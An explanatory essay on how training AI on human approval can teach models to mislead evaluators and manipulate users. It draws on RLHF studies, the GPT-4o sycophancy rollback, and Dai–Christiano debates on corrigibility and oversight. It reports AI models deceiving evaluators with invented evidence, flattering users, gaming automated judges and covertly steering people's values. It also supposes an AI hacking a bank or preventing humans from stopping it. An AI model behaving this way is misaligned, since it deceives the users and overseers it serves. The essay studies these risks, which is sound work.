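An earlier and more famous study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used human evaluators throughout its testing. It trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, and could see the story and the model's argument. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

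The researchers had reliable answers for comparison, because other people had answered the questions without a time limit and each program came with a full set of tests. For the questions, they used two reward models, one built for the task and one trained on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

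| What the model was trained on | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | All mistaken judgements, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which analyses the same experiment, reports a drop of 1.8 points in the middle row. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing between the two answers. They used the full three minutes both times, so they hadn't become lazy.

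After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and their evidence looked better, though some of it was invented, such as statistics on the economic benefits of free access to research. Its programs had fewer separate helper functions and were harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests. One program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to see.

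In 2026, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, much weakened these results. They found that the training code cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens (words or fragments of words), although the stories averaged about 5,000. They estimated that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model, which was given none of the story, couldn't have recognised it. When they repeated the training as published, the model picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time and argued for it.

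Chandna and colleagues then reran the general-reward experiment with the full stories and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. With the stories truncated again and the same newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat any of the human judging.

Wen's group replied in the version of the critique posted on LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argued that truncation is common in training software and that hiding the story imitates real evaluators, who have no time to check a long source. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended.

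The reply doesn't successfully defend the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, because a developer who noticed that the model couldn't see the question's source would fix it. But the human results still show how easily people accept wrong answers from a model that has learned to sound right when it can't be right. That can happen without a bug, wherever a task is too hard for the model and checking is too slow for the judge. The programming result also holds up better than the others. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if that and similar flaws explained most of the effect.

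Much of the later work concerns AI judges, which have a similar weakness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic verifiers, cites one that produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems. Other verifiers err more by rejecting correct answers, and one reward model rejected 39.2% of them. In an experiment closer to Wen's, researchers trained a model using rewards from a judge that scores each step of its reasoning. When they rephrased the model's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so that part must have come from wording. Adding more judges helps less than it might seem, because judges make the same mistakes. A panel of nine leading AI judges was worth about two independent votes.

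### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of this kind in a product was an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025, when more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

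OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains on several reward signals at once, covering things like correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

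An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen suddenly. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 2 points above a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering reply 3 points above the candid one. If ratings carry 35% of the weight, the candid reply wins by a quarter of a point. At 45%, the flattering reply wins by the same margin, so training pushes the model toward flattery even though neither signal's scores have changed.

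Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none of them named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI was already researching related issues, but its release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. It gave the test and trial results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the new version.

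The trial couldn't have settled the matter because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. The thumbs ratings were also a training signal. The testers knew OpenAI's Model Spec well, so they could judge the model against it, and not only by how pleasant its replies were.

OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. People's reactions exposed the problem, but only after the whole user base had the model. The fault was also unusually visible. An assistant that gave slightly overconfident financial advice would not have drawn the same reaction over a weekend.

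OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". The company's later account is more careful about causes. It describes user ratings as one of several factors and gives no figures to separate their effects. The case is therefore good evidence that a launch process built on approval can miss a serious fault, but weaker evidence about how much of the fault came from user ratings. OpenAI has since said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release on qualitative evidence alone, even when user trials look good.

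### Do satisfied users get accurate answers?

The testers' doubts would have mattered less if the ratings had been a good guide to reliability. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) examined how well ratings track reliability, using four versions of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it. The "soft-sycophantic" version was told to be supportive and criticise gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" version was told to put agreement ahead of accuracy.

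The four versions scored almost the same on a general-knowledge test, between 53% and 54%, but they differed when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three topics, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the versions and rated that version out of 5. The last two columns show how much higher people rated each version than the objective one, after statistical adjustment.

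| Version | Accuracy after pressure | Satisfaction, compared with objective | Respect, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.64 | +0.78 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | +0.71 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | +0.81 |

The objective version was the most accurate but got the worst ratings. The ratings also did not distinguish the baseline from a version that ended up right less than one time in ten. Training on these ratings would push the model away from the objective version and then exert no detectable pressure against further sycophancy. The baseline already sided with users' stated views 72–80% of the time on questions where 50% would be neutral.

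The study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. Participants discussed matters of opinion and never saw the assistant abandon a fact, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy separately. The instructions changed the assistant's warmth as well as its willingness to agree, so people may have objected to how the objective version disagreed. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference between the baseline and the sycophantic versions.

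It is also unclear whether this harmed the users. In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails, one of them a complaint about the wrong pair of headphones, and revised them with the assistant's feedback. Their drafts improved by about 0.3 points out of 5, with no significant difference between versions of the assistant. But the emails were easy, and bad advice does less harm when the user could have managed without help. People who discussed an opinion with the objective version more often became less confident in it (13.9% of discussions, against 3.6% for the baseline), which may have been useful, depending on the opinion.

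### Showing the evaluator a simulated outcome

The obvious remedy is to ask for feedback later, and the Princeton group avoids the wait by simulating the outcome. After each conversation, a simulated customer decides what to buy, and a language model called the *world model* predicts what happens next, for example that the television turns out to be 4K. The evaluator compares two conversations only after learning these outcomes. In the *partial* form of this method, the evaluator learns only about the product the customer bought, and in the *oracle* form about all the products.

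Training with partial hindsight raised the assistant's utility from −0.71 to +0.18. In the human study, participants rated the hindsight-trained assistant 3.69 out of 5 at first and 3.71 after learning the outcome. Their true utility averaged 0.43, against −0.16 with the other assistant, and regret fell from 64% to 23%. A developer who had collected only first ratings would have seen 3.69 for the hindsight-trained assistant and 3.74 for the other, and concluded that they were about equally good.

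The gains carried over to other tests but were smaller. On HaluEval, the hindsight-trained model did slightly better than the original, scoring 0.58 against 0.57 on question answering, so the method mostly avoided the damage that ordinary training had done. The hindsight-trained model also refused 71% of requests for private email addresses, compared with 62% for the original model and 58% after ordinary training.

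The world model doesn't have to be very good. When the group replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own much smaller model, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. They attribute this to the simulator being able to make its forecast without seeing the conversation. The forecast may be wrong, but the assistant can't bias it in its own favour through what it tells the customer, so training shouldn't encourage distortion.

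Independence stops the assistant from causing errors in the simulator's forecasts, but training can still exploit errors that the simulator already makes. In the savings example, suppose the simulator predicts that funds with a good recent record will keep rising. An assistant that recommends such funds will do well in every simulated future, so training will teach it to recommend them more, even if it never makes a false statement. Goodhart's law then applies to the simulator's forecasts instead of the user's.

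The experiments don't test for this because their outcomes were easy to predict. A table can list whether a television has 8K, but not a fund's return next year. The researchers acknowledge that situations with several stages and complicated causes will need more elaborate simulation. They also compared their simulated judge with people in only ten scenarios. It agreed with the majority in all ten, but a judge that agrees with the majority only 75% of the time would have about a 6% chance of doing the same.

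An evaluator with partial hindsight can also miss a harm. In one scenario, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks and couldn't see the prices. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained assistant told him that only the $950 one did. He bought it, found that the racks adjusted, and had no reason to complain, though by the payoff rule he scored 0.81 (770 ÷ 950) instead of 1. To notice the loss, the evaluator would have needed to know that a $770 dishwasher also had adjustable racks.

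How far ahead the simulation runs matters as well. The group prove that if the evaluator sees $N$ steps of the future, the error in comparing two assistants is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar r - \underline r$ is the gap between the best and worst possible reward in one step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, the weight that each step carries relative to the one before. The error shrinks exponentially, but the start can be slow. If a step is a day, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the reward gap is 1, the largest possible difference between two assistants is 100. After 90 days of hindsight the error could still be as large as 40, and after a year about 2.5. For a television, one step is enough. For advice about a career or a marriage, the evaluator might have to read a very long simulation, and believe it.

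### Waiting for the real outcome

Feedback based on real outcomes avoids the simulator's mistakes. In the small browser-extension study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, participants gave their second rating an average of 44 hours after the first. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, one of whom pointed out that the employer had repealed the policy. A simulator with the same outdated information would probably have approved the answer.

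The study collected far less data than the 10,000 comparisons in each Princeton setting, but scale is not really the obstacle. Each participant gave a second rating about 4.4 times a week. At that rate, 2,250 participants could supply about 10,000 second ratings in a week, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could find that many people.

A harder problem is that a real user acts on only one answer. The simulation can have the same customer act on each of two replies and compare the results, and RLHF uses this kind of comparison as feedback. Someone who followed the assistant's advice and was disappointed can't report how the other reply would have turned out. A developer can still compare large groups of users who had different versions of the model, but that shows how well each version did overall and gives little information about which of its thousands of replies to change.

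*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on designing AI for users' long-term well-being, describes the result as a problem of *credit assignment*, meaning that the further away an outcome is, the harder it is to tell which earlier action led to it. Later signals are also rarer and noisier, so training relies on whatever signal is plentiful, which is usually immediate approval. Companies that earn money from continued use also have little reason to reward a conversation that solves the problem and ends. Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated on delayed measures such as reduced regret and progress towards the user's goals.

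Later judgements can also be distorted. Gebreegziabher and colleagues can't tell whether their participants had become better judges or were showing hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. People will also rate a reckless investment that pays off above a sensible one that loses money. These errors partly cancel out across many users, but they add noise to an already weak signal. Linking a conversation to its consequences also requires monitoring what people do afterwards. The extension kept browsing records on the user's computer and asked permission before sharing each portion, but some participants still wanted finer control.

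After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should catch the case where a customer discovers that her television isn't 8K, but it may not catch an assistant that changes what she wants. The simulation wouldn't catch this either, since $V_{\text{fore}}$ and $V_{\text{hind}}$ use the same $U$. The Princeton group treats the user's preferences as fixed but unknown to the assistant, which is reasonable for a five-minute chat about televisions. But suppose the assistant persuades her that 8K is pointless and sells her a cheap 4K set, and a year later she is still pleased with it. If she sits too far from the screen to see the difference, that was good advice. If she sits close enough to see it, the advice may have been a sales trick, yet she would give the same rating.

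## Why human judgement and values can be attacked like an insecure system

If an assistant can talk a customer out of wanting an 8K television, a more capable one may be able to talk people out of wants that matter more. In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, gave a general reason to expect this. Machine learning systems misbehave on unusual inputs and on ordinary-looking inputs designed to fool them. People also learn their sense of what is good, so there are probably inputs that lead them to judge badly, and an AI might find those inputs.

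### Inputs that break a learned system

A program that learned to recognise animals from daytime photographs may fail at night. Researchers call this change between the conditions of learning and use *distributional shift*. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has searched for because it makes the system fail, and it can look harmless. In his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein describes a small change to a photograph that makes an image classifier mistake a bear for a truck. He worries that people could be controlled just as precisely. He sometimes loses two hours to Twitter, where an algorithm only rearranges existing posts, and thinks he "wouldn't stand a chance" against video, sound and text generated live for his particular brain.

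Dai is concerned with values. He imagines a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem conscious, and asks whether the player may switch it off. Does it help if she saves the game first but never means to resume it, or if an identical copy is running on another machine? Leaving the game on could also be wrong, because it may waste resources that could do more good elsewhere. Gut feeling is a poor guide here because it formed in a world without such creatures.

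Paul Christiano agreed that some inputs make people behave badly, but asked what else the comparison with machine learning adds. Dai replied that the comparison had changed his estimate of how bad the problem is. He had thought of human judgement as being like buggy software that fails in a few rare cases. He now thought that people may judge sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations.

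The evidence from vision gives this stronger claim little support, and none of it concerns values. Images designed to fool several classifiers at once can also sway people who see them for a fraction of a second. But in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed data from a prominent paper, ran five experiments of their own, and found that people and image networks agree about adversarial images much less than that paper had reported. The agreement they did find depended on the choice of images and the design of the experiment.

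A few rare weak points in human judgement are enough to make an AI that searches for them dangerous. Suppose that only one message in a million would badly mislead a particular evaluator. If she reads a hundred random messages a day, she will meet one about every 27 years. An AI that drafts ten million messages and can predict their effects on her will find about ten. Training an AI for approval is a kind of search. Dai's stronger claim matters more when nobody is searching and people are in a world unlike the one that shaped their judgement.

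### Corruption by accident and corruption on purpose

A well-meaning AI could put people in that position. Dai's examples include giving them so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up, and offering options that some part of their motivation can't resist, like stronger versions of today's video games. An AI that tries to learn what its user likes best by proposing things and keeping whatever she responds to most is in effect searching for adversarial examples to her values. It might also, at her request, produce a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

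Rohin Shah, who summarised Dai's posts in his newsletter on alignment research, described a possible future in which everyone lives on pleasant drugs with no side effects. He thought it unlikely that anyone would then check whether this was what they had wanted. Dai grants that people would invent new addictions without AI, but he fears that AI will speed up their invention more than the understanding of how to handle them.

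Corruption can also be deliberate. Even if every AI faithfully serves its owner, Alice can tell hers to change Bob's values to her advantage, and she has a reason to do so even when Bob loses more than she gains. Dai thinks the attacker has an easier job than the defender. Alice's AI can check whether Bob now believes or does what she wants, and it can learn from each attempt. An AI that protects Bob has no such measure of success, because when Bob changes his mind, he may have been manipulated or he may have learned something. Bob could cut himself off from everyone, including friends who might be passing on an AI's message, but then he would stop learning from them.

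Another imbalance Dai sees is that people with simple values can protect them from manipulation more easily than people who are unsure of theirs. Someone convinced that only the glory of his god matters can have his AI block every message that might change his mind, but someone who thinks she may be wrong about morality would lose the chance to find out if she did the same.

### Whether a defender can keep up

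In a later exchange with Dai, Christiano argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. An attacker who drafts many messages and sends the most effective one must predict how each will affect the reader. If the reader has an equally capable AI, it can make the same predictions and warn the reader.

He gave a simple model of this. Let $X$ be the judgement that the reader would reach after ideal reflection, and $X'$ the judgement that the reader actually reaches. The reader's AI treats $X'$ as evidence and forms its own best estimate of $X$, called $X''$. The attacker sends a message to distort $X'$, hoping to distort $X''$ as well.

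If the reader's AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't predictably push the estimate $X''$ in any chosen direction, because a good estimate already accounts for every foreseeable influence. Similarly, someone who knows a thermometer has been near a flame won't conclude from its reading that the room is hot. But the attacker can still do damage, because a message that distorts $X'$ leaves the AI with weaker evidence of what the reader would want.

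Christiano lists gaps between the model and reality, including that nobody has a definition of ideal reflection and that an attacker may know things about other people that the defender doesn't. Dai pressed him on a philosophical conversation that looks normal but is designed to lead the reader to a chosen view. The attacker's AI could come up with several natural replies at each turn and pick the one that moves the reader furthest toward that view.

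Suppose ordinary remarks shift a reader's confidence in a view by amounts that follow a bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. An attacker who picks the best of five remarks each time will shift it by about 1.16 points per remark on average. One such remark doesn't prove manipulation, since about one ordinary remark in eight shifts confidence at least as much. After seven, the total shift averages about 8.1 points, roughly three times the 2.6-point standard deviation for seven ordinary remarks. By then the defender could notice, as Christiano expected, that the errors keep pointing the same way.

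The calculation assumes, however, that honest remarks don't push either way on average. If the view is correct, an honest conversation will also push steadily towards it. The defender hasn't seen the remarks the attacker discarded, so the defender can't tell a rigged conversation from a good argument. Christiano thinks this happens only when the right conclusion depends on something that other people know but the reader and his AI don't. Dai thinks moral philosophy is often like that, because nobody has a reliable way to tell which kinds of philosophical reasoning lead to the truth.

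A defence can also do harm. If the reader's AI flags anything that an uncompromised friend would be unlikely to say, it will also flag the friend's real changes of mind, and people may learn to say only what the filters expect. Christiano would rather have the AI judge each message by its effects than guess whether the sender has been compromised. They disagree mainly about how often a capable defender would face a question that it couldn't judge on its merits. This would rarely happen with a fraudulent investment offer, but it might well happen with an argument about what people owe to the creatures in the game.

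### Whether careful reasoning is enough

People also have defences. Shah thought the analogy between human judgement and machine learning was weaker than it seems because people can reason explicitly and know something about the limits of their knowledge. He expected quick value judgements to be "horribly wrong" in unfamiliar settings, but wasn't convinced that considered ones would be. Explicit reasoning has worked far outside the environment humans evolved in, whereas an image classifier can fail on pictures very similar to those it learned from.

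Another participant in the discussion trusted gut feeling more than reasoning, because a grand theory may lead people to conclude that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, even though they instinctively feel it is wrong. Dai eventually answered that intuition and reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, for example when someone reasons towards what he already wants to believe, or a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai suggests that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults may be cases where human manipulators got past both checks.

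Research on image classifiers gives another reason for doubt. Adversarial examples that fool one network often fool others with quite different designs, so adding more networks mostly doesn't help. Intuition and reasoning differ more than two networks do, but they draw on the same memories and trusted sources. Shah ended up agreeing, on balance, that people can probably encounter persuasive but wrong arguments, though he thought the case was less clear than it is for image classifiers.

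He also suggested leaving the problem for later. If researchers improve safety in step with AI's abilities, they can hand the problem to future people and systems that are better equipped to solve it. Christiano hoped that people could postpone hard moral reflection until the fastest period of technological change was over, but he was less sure that they would. They might go on arguing online and tell their AIs not to interfere.

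Postponement looks less comfortable now than in 2018, since people already discuss their relationships and beliefs with AI at length. Some Claude users have regretted messages they let it write. These cases are small in scale, but the users hadn't set out to do moral philosophy. They were dealing with a partner or a friend, and Claude influenced them while helping.

### Whether a person's values can be wrong

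One commenter doubted that it makes sense to talk about attacking values. An image classifier that labels a bear as a truck is wrong because the image shows a bear. He argued that no outside fact like this can make a person's values wrong, so they can't be mistaken by their own standard. He expected to be indifferent between two utterly alien situations, and if he came to prefer one after learning more, that would be a change in his beliefs, not his values.

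Dai had no formal answer. He pointed out that people already regard some values as more arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned as a child in familiar circumstances, or that has a deep philosophical justification, seems more truly theirs than one caused by a cosmic ray striking their brain. He thought values applied far outside the situations they came from were more like those caused by a cosmic ray, and that it would be odd for an AI to maximise them.

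People can recognise a weakness in their judgement without being protected from it at the time. They often see the next day what they couldn't see when they were angry or when a salesman was in the room. This answers the second half of the objection that either nobody can ever identify the situations in which human values misfire, and the problem is hopeless, or people can identify them and are therefore immune.

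Still, the commenter had a point. Comparing someone's new values with their old ones won't show whether the change was for the worse, since each set is better by its own standard. It is easier to examine how the change came about, and that requires a definition of manipulation.

*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) first describes manipulation broadly, as a means of getting a person to do something she wasn't initially inclined to do. A doctor who explains a test result can also do that, so the definition needs narrowing. *Persuasion* changes a person's mind by giving reasons that she can inspect and reject. *Teaching* also improves her ability to judge, including her ability to catch the teacher's mistakes. *Honest influence* is broader and includes encouragement, setting a good example or openly offering a discount. It may involve no argument, but it doesn't depend on her misunderstanding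 what is going on. *Manipulation* changes beliefs, wants or choices by covert or deceptive means, or by exploiting weaknesses in a person's judgement.

### Five tests and two hard cases

These definitions are easy to apply to a forged document or a clear proof. Two harder cases show where they strain.

The first is a selective argument. The assistant tells the woman with savings that a fund has risen every year for eight years and charges low fees. Both statements are true, but the assistant leaves out that the fund lost 40% of its value the year before those eight.

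The second example is a lonely man who talks to an assistant every evening for a year. The assistant replies warmly and at length when he mentions a certain religious community, and briefly when he mentions anything else. He joins the community, is happy there, and says the conversations were the best thing that ever happened to him.

| An influence is manipulation if… | Selective argument | Grateful convert |
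|---|---|---|
| the person can't see how it works | Yes, unless she knows that the assistant is selecting | Yes, unless he noticed the pattern |
| the influencer intends to lead the person astray | Unclear for a trained model | Unclear for a trained model |
| it harms the person | Depends on how the fund does | No, as far as he can tell |
| it bypasses the person's reason | No, she reasons well from what she has | Largely yes |
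| the person rejects it on learning the facts | Probably yes | Probably no |

No test gives a firm yes in both cases, and each has problems elsewhere. Some manipulation happens in the open, which is a problem for the popular test of covertness, even though its defenders usually claim only that all manipulation is hidden, not that everything hidden is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to choose one option over another. He might nag her continually, or make clear that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship unless she gives in. Tonya can see what he is doing, and it may still work.

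A test of intent handles Irving's case better, but it fits AI badly. Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the most influential account, which treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator considers the norms of belief, desire or emotion. Klenk grants that this account avoids the counterexamples that defeated theories based on hidden influence or on bypassing reason, but he rejects it too. Under this account, a chatbot can manipulate people only if it has a view about how they ought to believe or feel. A model that learned to leave out bad years because evaluators preferred the shorter answer may have no such view.

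In 2023, Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger proposed a definition that avoids this problem. They call a system manipulative if it acts *as if* it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. An investigator can then look at the model's behaviour, such as whether it omits bad years more often when the user is close to buying, without settling whether it has intentions. The definition still requires covertness, so it excludes open emotional blackmail.

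Harm is a poor test of manipulation because the outcome can depend on luck. Under that test, using a selective argument to sell a fund would not count as manipulation if the fund rose, while an honest adviser who recommended the same fund would look like a manipulator if it fell. Manipulation also can't be defined as influence that bypasses reason, because emotions often help people to judge. A photograph of a famine may move someone to give money without any argument, and she may understand the situation better for having seen it.

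Developers can ask people later whether they endorse how they were influenced, but the answers don't always reveal manipulation. The test works in the savings case, because the woman will probably object once she learns about the missing year. The convert will not object, and an investigator can learn little from his gratitude. He would be just as grateful if he had come to the faith by reading and arguing for a year, and the influence may have produced the standard by which he now approves of it. Asking his earlier self would be no better, because people's earlier selves would have rejected plenty of changes that were real learning.

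One can ask him about the method rather than the outcome. If he saw the transcripts, he might say that he is glad to be where he is but angry about how he got there. That answer would be more informative than his gratitude, though his new loyalties could bias it too.

Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is negligent influence, in which the influencer doesn't choose the method for its power to reveal reasons. This suggests asking whether the same method would have worked equally well if the conclusion had been wrong. Leaving out the bad year would sell a terrible fund as easily as a good one. Rewarding a lonely man with attention could have led him into almost any community. A sound explanation of compound interest, by contrast, is hard to turn into an equally convincing explanation of something false. With this question, we can identify both hard cases as manipulation without relying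 on harm, intention or the convert's approval.

One test of a method of persuasion is whether it would also have worked for the wrong conclusion. The answer is a matter of degree, because a charming teacher could also make some falsehoods attractive. On the deepest moral questions, the test runs into the problem that Dai raised with Christiano, because applying it requires knowing which conclusion is wrong.

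### How much to show the overseer

If some inputs can corrupt a person's judgement, developers might protect her by controlling what she sees. Dai examined this idea earlier in 2018 in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a response to Christiano's iterated amplification training scheme. In this scheme, an overseer answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for copies of an AI to answer. A new AI then learns to give the combined answer directly, and copies of it help her with harder questions. Her judgement shapes every round, so an input that corrupted it could affect all later rounds.

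Christiano proposed protecting people by showing them only small pieces of information, partly because this limits how many different pieces are possible. If a piece carries 30 bits, as much as the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions, there are only about a billion possible pieces, and developers could hope to check how people respond to the common ones. For a paragraph of 500 letters, at roughly one bit per letter, there are about $10^{150}$ possible paragraphs, too many to check, and a manipulative one may be among them.

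However, small pieces of a task leave out the context that judgement needs. A translator knows far more than she can explain, and she can't use most of that knowledge if she sees only one word at a time. Dai argues that the same is true of understanding a request and of being helpful while leaving the user in control. An overseer who works on fragments will take words too literally and fail to notice that a request is ambiguous. Christiano had openly accepted this loss, describing an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common queries.

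Showing the overseer large pieces of material may corrupt her judgement, which the AI then learns from. Small pieces keep her safe, but the AI then misses much of what she knows. Having it learn the missing knowledge from other people doesn't help, because they must also see the material in large or small pieces, which creates the same problem.

Evaluators of ordinary chatbots face a similar problem. They cannot tell from a single reply that an assistant is gradually turning its user against other people, but if they read all the months of conversation, the messages that persuaded the user could persuade them too.

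Christiano replied that Dai was asking for too much. *Corrigibility* is an AI's disposition to let people correct it and to help them do so, and Christiano didn't think it required a subtle understanding of people. Dai had imagined an assistant that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it, or if it weakened her usual ways of learning what it was doing. An AI has to do these things actively, so they are easier to rule out than every possible misunderstanding.

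The same distinction applies to planning. An AI looking for the fastest way to make toast might reason backwards from the goal and decide to make sure that no human can stop it. Christiano wants it to recognise that step as bad, whatever it knows about the user's taste in toast. He hopes to begin with a simple core of reasoning that never tries to escape correction and becomes more competent with each round, including at modelling users and spotting ambiguity. He is not optimistic about finding a core that is already good at those things.

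Dai accepted that he had misunderstood the term and added a note to his post, but the reply answers only part of his argument. Christiano agreed that a small core can't reliably detect ambiguities and errors, and he conceded that even a successful core would leave open the question "Can we avoid value drift over the process of deliberation?" Both men wanted experiments to find out whether a workable size of piece exists.

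### Whether corrigibility protects a manipulable person

A corrigible AI helps its overseer correct it, so it won't mislead her to avoid correction. But it may still corrupt her judgement or values by accident, and it doesn't stop somebody else's AI from manipulating her. Dai said that corrigibility is in some ways opposed to safety, because an AI that accepts every correction will accept corrections from a person whose judgement has already gone wrong.

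Christiano's answer was that an AI can be corrigible by anyone, so developers could choose someone better than a distracted person. The AI might defer to an idealised version of the user who has had time to think in a safe environment. Shah was inclined to trust people who actually face a situation more than idealised people who consider it from afar. Christiano replied that if an experience improves someone's judgement, the idealised person can choose to have it. Nobody can consult the idealised person, so the AI has to estimate what she would say, mostly from what real people say now.

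A company can't replace the user with a better judge, either, because the system exists to help that user get what she wants. Christiano distinguishes the overseer who trains a system from the person who eventually uses it, roughly a Google engineer and a visitor to Google's website. The company can train its overseers and limit what they see, but it has to serve users with whatever weaknesses they have.

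Shah proposed that AI systems take on new kinds of action gradually, so that people have time to work out what they want. Employees usually know which decisions to take to a manager, and an AI could likewise ask before doing anything a person would find crazy. Dai objected that when an AI asks someone about an unprecedented choice, the way it puts the question might corrupt that person's judgement or values. He compared the human to a badly designed AI, full of security holes, which has passed tests only on a narrow range of questions. An AI that avoids every question that might corrupt someone will often be unable to act, and less careful competitors will overtake it.

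Giving up corrigibility also has a serious drawback. An AI that overrides its user whenever it judges that someone has manipulated her must be right about the manipulation, and an AI that merely disagreed with her could give the same justification. Christiano notes that a system which effectively pursued someone's long-term values would probably take power away from her in the short term, partly for her own safety. She would have to trust that it had understood her values, and would be unable to correct it if it hadn't.

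A corrigible assistant avoids that danger, but it has no reason to resist when its user's values drift. For example, months of conversation have left the woman caring more about quick gains. When she asks for the riskier fund, the assistant may point out the risk, which she already understands, and then buy the fund for her. If she tells the developer that the warnings are tiresome, the assistant will accept that correction too.

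## How optimising for approval can change the person who approves

The woman with savings came to care more about quick gains, although nothing in the assistant's training encouraged that change. Once a developer trains the assistant on her approval, the training can favour such changes, because a system can win more approval either by doing better work or by making the person easier to please. The approval scores don't show which of these happened.

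Developers of recommender systems, the software that picks the posts, videos or articles people see, met this problem before developers of chatbots did. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender that is scored on how well it predicts which articles readers will click. Its predictions improve if it learns more about its readers, but also if the readers become more predictable, for instance because people with varied tastes leave the site or because everyone's interests shrink to one topic. The paper considers changing the readers to be cheating, since the developer only wanted better predictions, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two ways of improving.

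An AI can change people in this way without intending to manipulate them. Suppose a recommender shows different readers slightly different mixes of articles, and after each visit an algorithm makes the choices that led to more clicks a little more likely. If one mix narrows its readers' interests early in the visit, those readers click more reliably later, and the algorithm strengthens the choices that narrowed their interests. This can happen even if the program has no model of what readers like.

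### Incentives that training hides or reveals

A recommender would do better in the long run if its readers were more predictable, but its training rewards it only for the next click. Krueger's group call such an incentive *hidden* and showed that changing the training method can reveal it even when the score stays the same.

Their simplest demonstration is a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but costs a point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained their agents to maximise only the current round's points, so the agents should have defected, and with ordinary training they did. Cooperating stands for anything that lowers approval now and raises it later, such as spending a day changing a reader's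 tastes.

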